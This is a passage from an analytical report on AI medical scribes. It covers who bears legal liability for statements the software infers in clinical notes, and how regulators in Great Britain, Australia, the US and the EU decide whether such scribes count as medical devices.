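Suppose the scribe had labelled the finding about the calf "Inferred from the patient's answer. No examination recorded." The label would be part of the evidence if the product kept it, and its effect would depend on what the doctor did next. Courts don't seem to have considered such labels yet, so the table applies general principles.

| What the doctor did | How the label could help her | How it could hurt her |
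|---|---|---|
| Changed the finding to "not examined" | The edit shows that she read the draft critically | Hardly at all |
| Confirmed the finding individually | It shows that she considered the statement, which helps if it was true | If it was false, she can't easily call it an oversight |
| Signed without touching it | Hardly at all | The patient's lawyer can show that she had a warning |

Doctors would still be responsible for an unlabelled note, though the last row may worry them enough to make them prefer scribes without labels. Labels make it easier to prove that a doctor was careless if she doesn't check them, but they may prevent the injury and the lawsuit if she acts on them. If labels work, prevention should matter more, though nobody has measured either effect.

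The number of labels matters too. At 14 marks per note, a doctor with 20 patients a day would sign notes containing about 280 marks daily, compared with 80 at four marks per note. She can't consider 280 warnings carefully, yet a lawyer could build a case on one she missed. A vendor could even protect itself by marking almost everything as inferred, leaving the doctor to answer for it. Courts would have good reason to ask whether a label gave the doctor a useful warning or only shifted the blame to her.

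Ratings that the clinician never sees, as seems to be the case with Abridge's, could have the opposite effect. If a vendor's records showed that its software had rated a harmful statement "questionable" but left it unmarked in the draft, the patient's lawyer would probably focus more on the vendor.

Malpractice insurers have begun to raise this issue. In *Using AI medical scribes*, TMLT asks doctors to consider how their records distinguish a physician's observations from AI-generated content. Most of today's products don't make that distinction. *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* also points out that there are no established standards for audit trails of how a note was written. A doctor who carefully checked an inference may therefore have no way to prove it.

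### Drafts, transcripts and recordings as evidence

An AI scribe can leave a recording, a transcript and a draft as well as the signed note. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* warns that lawyers or complaint investigators could request the recording, transcript or draft, and that their status relative to the official record is unclear.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor who wrote about the legal problems of AI scribes with Ritzman and Cahill in 2025, calls this extra material a "shadow record". In Harvard Law Today's *AI is transforming health care and the law could help safeguard innovation*, he imagines a lawsuit that uncovers three versions of a visit with discrepancies between them. He recommends that hospitals treat unsigned versions as drafts and decide well before any lawsuit when to destroy them. *Always On*, from the American malpractice insurer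 ProAssurance, adds that following such a deletion policy consistently should help a practice defend against accusations of destroying evidence.

This is sensible advice for limiting a hospital's legal exposure, but it disadvantages patients and sometimes doctors. Gerke and Simon (2025) point out in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies' Influences* that once the recording is gone, a physician looking for errors may have only her memory to rely on. The psychiatrist whose note omitted a suicide assessment would want the recording, because it might be the only proof that she had asked the right questions.

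Recordings are better evidence about some statements than others. Audio of the telephone visit would settle whether the doctor examined the man's calf. Audio of the cough visit would show that nobody blamed lisinopril aloud, but not whether the doctor had privately reached that conclusion. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* makes the general point that a transcript captures the reasoning people express and supports only weaker conclusions about reasoning they don't. The Australian Lawyers Alliance says that a party who relies on a transcript in court may also have to prove that it is authentic and unaltered.

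### Lawsuits about recording and lawsuits about content

The lawsuits that have drawn attention to AI listening mostly concern consent. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, an AI-enabled phone service allegedly recorded and analysed patients' calls in secret. A federal court in Illinois dismissed the wiretapping claims on January 13, 2026, but left room for an amended complaint, according to the blog post *AI Is Listening in Your Doctor's Office* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent* reports that 11 American states require everyone in a conversation to agree before anyone records it.

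Consent to a recording can also be too narrow to cover its later use. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which patients had agreed to let a chiropractor record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law.

None of these cases depended on whether a medical note was true. A clinic can get valid consent to record a patient and still file a note describing an examination that never happened, so decisions about recording give little guidance on who is legally responsible for an inferred statement.

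Claims about content are much rarer. Cohen told Harvard Law Today that there had been "shockingly few" malpractice cases involving AI of any kind, and that insurers had told him they received very few claims. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* also finds little case law on how to divide fault among the parties. Cohen doesn't know whether cases are scarce because the technology is too new. Another possible reason is that patients rarely learn that AI wrote the sentence that harmed them, since the signed note usually doesn't show it.

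Errors by older dictation software show how such a claim could arise. Topaz and colleagues describe a report in which speech recognition turned "normal vascular flow" into "no vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another case, an error about a tumour's location led to surgery on the wrong site. In *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence*, Gerke (2025) expects cancer care to be especially prone to scribe errors because each of more than 400 types of cancer has its own terminology.

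### When a patient asks for a correction

Patients can catch some errors that clinicians miss, as did the woman whose note included invented drug use. Gerke and Simon recommend giving patients easy online access to their notes and explaining in plain language their rights to correct the notes. They also caution against making patients feel that catching errors is their job.

In the United States, federal privacy rules let patients ask for their records to be amended, but the provider can refuse if it considers the record accurate and complete. The patient can then file a statement of disagreement. British data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the law, advises that it may be difficult to call an opinion inaccurate if the record makes clear that it is an opinion and whose it is.

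An unlabelled inference doesn't meet that condition. "The cough is a side effect of lisinopril" reads as a fact, and if the doctor never considered it, it isn't her opinion either. A patient who disputes the sentence may have to argue with a doctor who can't remember whether the inference was hers. If the sentence were labelled, the patient could ask her whether she agrees with the software's inference.

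Noridian tells clinicians to mark every amendment and to keep the original text, the new text, the date and the author identifiable. For the telephone visit, the doctor could add "Telephone consultation, no examination performed" and leave the old finding visible but marked as an error. Deleting it after a complaint would look much worse than the original mistake. She would also have to tell her colleague and anyone else who had received the note, because correcting her own copy doesn't change theirs.

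## When do regulators treat a scribe that infers as a medical device?

Regulators in Great Britain and Australia treat an AI scribe as a medical device if it is intended to suggest diagnoses or treatments, but not if it only transcribes or summarises a visit. This distinction is close to the one between inferred and transcribed statements. But regulators classify products and features rather than individual sentences, so a scribe that is not a medical device can still write an inference into a note.

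Classification as a medical device mainly affects the scribe's manufacturer, which then has to meet safety and performance requirements. The clinician who signs the note is responsible for it whether or not the scribe is a device.

### Great Britain

Under the current guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (July 29, 2026), a scribe is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment. The MHRA judges that intent by the product's instructions, labelling and advertising.

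The guidance gives nine examples. A scribe isn't a medical device if it only produces transcripts, summaries and draft letters, even if the letters include facts from the patient's record. It can also suggest clinical codes without becoming a device, provided it matches them to conditions somebody named and doesn't "deduce diagnoses or codes from any implicit information". A scribe with an optional "generated insights" feature that proposes diagnoses is a device, regardless of any disclaimers.

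Advertising alone can also change whether a scribe counts as a medical device. In one example, a scribe that only summarises becomes a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". Two scribes that write identical notes could therefore have different legal statuses.

Most scribes that count as devices would fall into Class I, the lowest-risk group, or Class IIa. Software belongs in Class IIa if it provides a diagnosis by itself, supplies decisive information for one, or comes with claims that it can support a clinician's diagnostic work. An independent body has to certify Class IIa software.

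British policy was stricter in 2025, when NHS England told the health service to stop deploying scribes that weren't at least Class I devices, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* counted 118 scribes on offer to British clinicians that November, of which only nine explicitly claimed Class I status. The rules may change again, because a national commission published recommendations for a future framework in September 2026.

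### Australia

Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) uses a test closer to the wording of the note. According to its page on digital scribes, as it stood on October 22, 2026, a scribe isn't a medical device if it only turns conversations into written records without adding clinical content "not explicitly stated by the health professional". The page's examples allow anything discussed during the visit, including what the patient said, although the quoted wording mentions only the health professional. A scribe is likely to be a device if it suggests diagnoses, treatments or investigations, or generates clinical conclusions.

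An earlier version of the test, quoted in GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*, exempted only scribes that worked "without performing analysis or interpretation". Summarising a conversation without interpreting it is hard, and the current page lists summarising as an administrative task.

Most of the TGA's examples closely follow the MHRA's, but the one about discharge summaries adds the condition that the scribe must not determine what is relevant in the patient's record. A language model would struggle to meet this condition because any summary shorter than the chart leaves something out. Elsewhere on the page, the TGA treats a scribe that selects information as a device only if the purpose is to generate diagnostic or treatment suggestions. A vendor whose scribe reads the chart can't be sure which rule applies.

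Suppliers must enter a device in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it, remove the function that makes it a device, or stop supplying it. Some decision support software is exempt from registration, though it remains a regulated device. To be exempt, a scribe may only make recommendations to a health professional, must not replace the professional's judgment, and must show how it generated each recommendation. It also must not analyse information from another medical device, which would probably exclude a scribe that inferred low sodium from a laboratory analyser's result.

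### The United States and the European Union

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a general test for decision support software from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- it doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices;
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record;
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment;
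- it lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition matters most for inferred statements. A draft that lists "peptic ulcer disease" without explanation gives the clinician no reasoning to review. A label naming the symptoms and drugs behind the diagnosis might satisfy the condition. Software that doesn't meet it may need FDA authorisation before sale. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance and became more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

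Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, a scribe's status also depends on its intended purpose. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions belongs in Class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it. A scribe that qualifies as Class I in Great Britain could therefore need independent certification in the EU and in Northern Ireland, where the EU regulation applies.

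The EU's AI Act of 2024 also classes AI devices that need such an assessment as high-risk systems, which adds duties on risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

### Three outputs under the four sets of rules

The table applies the rules to a scribe designed to produce each output. The American and European entries are less certain because they are based on general software rules, not on examples about scribes.

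| Output | Great Britain | Australia | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Postprandial pain", after the patient reports pain after every meal | Not a device | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| "Gastroenteritis", which the doctor named aloud | Not a device | Not a device | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| "Peptic ulcer disease", which nobody mentioned | Device | Device, possibly exempt from registration | Device unless it meets all four conditions | Device, Class IIa or higher |

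The last row assumes that the manufacturer meant the scribe to propose diagnoses. If a scribe sold for summarising adds the same diagnosis by accident, it is less clear whether the scribe is a medical device. According to the MHRA, unintended outputs, including hallucinations, don't in themselves give a product a new purpose. The invented examinations that Fox and colleagues found in telephone notes would therefore not be enough to make those scribes devices.

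The MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce the known risk of hallucination through design before resorting to warnings. Its guidance doesn't cover products that aren't medical devices, so for those English hospitals have to rely on other rules, such as the NHS clinical safety standard for suppliers of digital products.

The TGA has more scope to regulate scribes, because it also considers how a reasonable user would use a scribe given its design and functions. If a scribe regularly wrote unspoken diagnoses into the assessment, and clinicians came to depend on them, a vendor would find it hard to argue that the scribe's purpose was purely administrative. The TGA doesn't specify how often a scribe would have to do this.

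These tests could discourage vendors from labelling inferences, because both regulators treat the way a manufacturer presents its product as evidence of its purpose. A vendor whose scribe displays "diagnosis inferred by the software" discloses that it adds clinical content, while a competitor that leaves the same diagnosis unmarked can more easily present its scribe as a summariser. Regulators could remove this incentive by stating that a label meant to help clinicians find unintended inferences does not give a scribe a medical purpose.

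Prompts about missing information raise a similar problem. The MHRA allows reminders about potentially missing data, and the TGA allows checks for empty fields. But NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* says suppliers should guard against users getting a scribe to "identify missing consultation components", especially if the scribe isn't registered as a device. A reminder that the examination field is blank should be acceptable everywhere. A prompt that the doctor forgot to ask about black stools is closer to clinical advice, even though it might prevent the note from wrongly saying that the patient denied having them.

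### Do any rules require labels?

The British and Australian guidance both rely on clinicians to check the draft, and neither requires scribes to label inferred statements. In its guidance, NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve all output before any further action. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, makes users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. The TGA likewise holds health professionals responsible for verifying what enters the record.

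NHS England suggests that buyers ask suppliers whether a scribe takes its summary directly from the transcript or combines information into something new, and whether the clinician can still read the transcript once the note is finished. These questions are useful, but they concern the product as a whole, so a supplier could answer both satisfactorily and still deliver notes that don't show whether a diagnosis was spoken or inferred.

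The Australian exemption and the American test come closer because both favour software that shows the basis of a recommendation, but they cover only recommendations. A vendor that says its scribe makes none has no reason to use either provision, and the scribe's unintended inferences can remain unexplained.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic text in a machine-readable form, a requirement originally set to start in August 2026. Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or don't substantially change the input or its meaning. This distinction is similar to the one between rewording and inferring, but it is unclear how the exemption applies to clinical notes. Like HL7's AIAST code, the mark shows only that AI generated the text.

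A California law in force since January 2025 requires health providers to add a disclaimer to AI-generated messages that give patients clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. The law doesn't cover clinical notes, but it relies on the same assumption as the British and Australian guidance, that a clinician who reviews the text will notice what the AI got wrong.

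### Enforcement

Australia has moved furthest towards enforcement. The TGA concluded in a July 2025 report on medical software that some scribe functions met the definition of a medical device and that suppliers were "potentially" breaking the law, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*.

The TGA then identified about 100 suppliers and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered. It examined 12 of the most widely used scribes in detail, from companies including Heidi and Microsoft. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports the results:

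| TGA's conclusion | Scribes |
|---|---|
| Has functions likely to make it a device | 8 |
| More information needed | 2 |
| Unlikely to be a device | 2 |

These figures describe what the products can do and don't measure how often their notes are wrong. They may also overstate the share of all scribes affected, since the most popular products may have more features than the rest. The TGA also found that users may be unable to tell how a scribe selected or generated the information behind a recommendation, which makes it hard to judge whether the recommendation is reliable.

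On August 3, 2026, TGA official Tracey Duffy told a conference that the review had "moved into compliance action" against suppliers whose scribes operated as devices without approval. According to The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026), she said action could follow over the next 12 months and that the TGA planned no new legislation. No supplier appears to have been publicly penalised so far.

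England relies more on suppliers' own declarations. NHS England keeps a registry of scribe suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) reports that England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body has opened an investigation.

### Should regulators assess each function separately?

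Roth and Ayers argue that the history, observations and clinical reasoning a scribe produces may need different levels of scrutiny. Checking accuracy against the transcript may be enough for a history, but a diagnosis also needs clinical validation. If regulators applied one standard to the whole scribe, the stricter one would burden simple transcription and the looser one would let untested diagnoses through.

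Patients seem to make a similar distinction. Roth and Ayers cite a survey of 103 patients at one site, in which 63% were comfortable with AI for routine notes, 43% with AI support for treatment planning and 30% for diagnosis. The survey counted observations as part of routine notes, so it doesn't show whether patients would want observations treated separately.

The TGA accepts that one scribe can contain both device and non-device functions, and it requires the manufacturer to describe the purpose of each. But most of the functions in its examples are features a user would recognise, such as a button that generates insights, and they don't correspond to the parts of an ordinary note.

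The main objection is that a commercial scribe may write the whole note in a single pass of one language model, which leaves no separate diagnostic component to approve or switch off. Removing the insights button wouldn't stop the model from inferring diabetes from metformin and putting it in the history. Approving each section separately could also miss errors that carry over from an inferred observation to the assessment.

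Roth and Ayers' answer is to judge the note against the evidence the scribe had, because they think current methods for explaining how models work are too immature for regulators to rely on. A regulator could, for example, give a scribe recordings of visits in which nobody states a diagnosis and count the notes that contain one anyway. If none did, the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, would be about:

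3 ÷ number of notes tested

Three hundred clean notes would put the rate below about 1% for similar visits. Telephone consultations could be used in the same way to test for invented examinations. The result would apply only to the version and templates tested, so the vendor would have to repeat the test after major updates.

The regulator would also have to define what counts as an unstated diagnosis before testing began. The wording of that definition could determine whether a vendor passed, just as Fox and colleagues' error counts depended on the instruction to the reviewing model. The regulator would therefore need to publish its instructions and apply them to every product.
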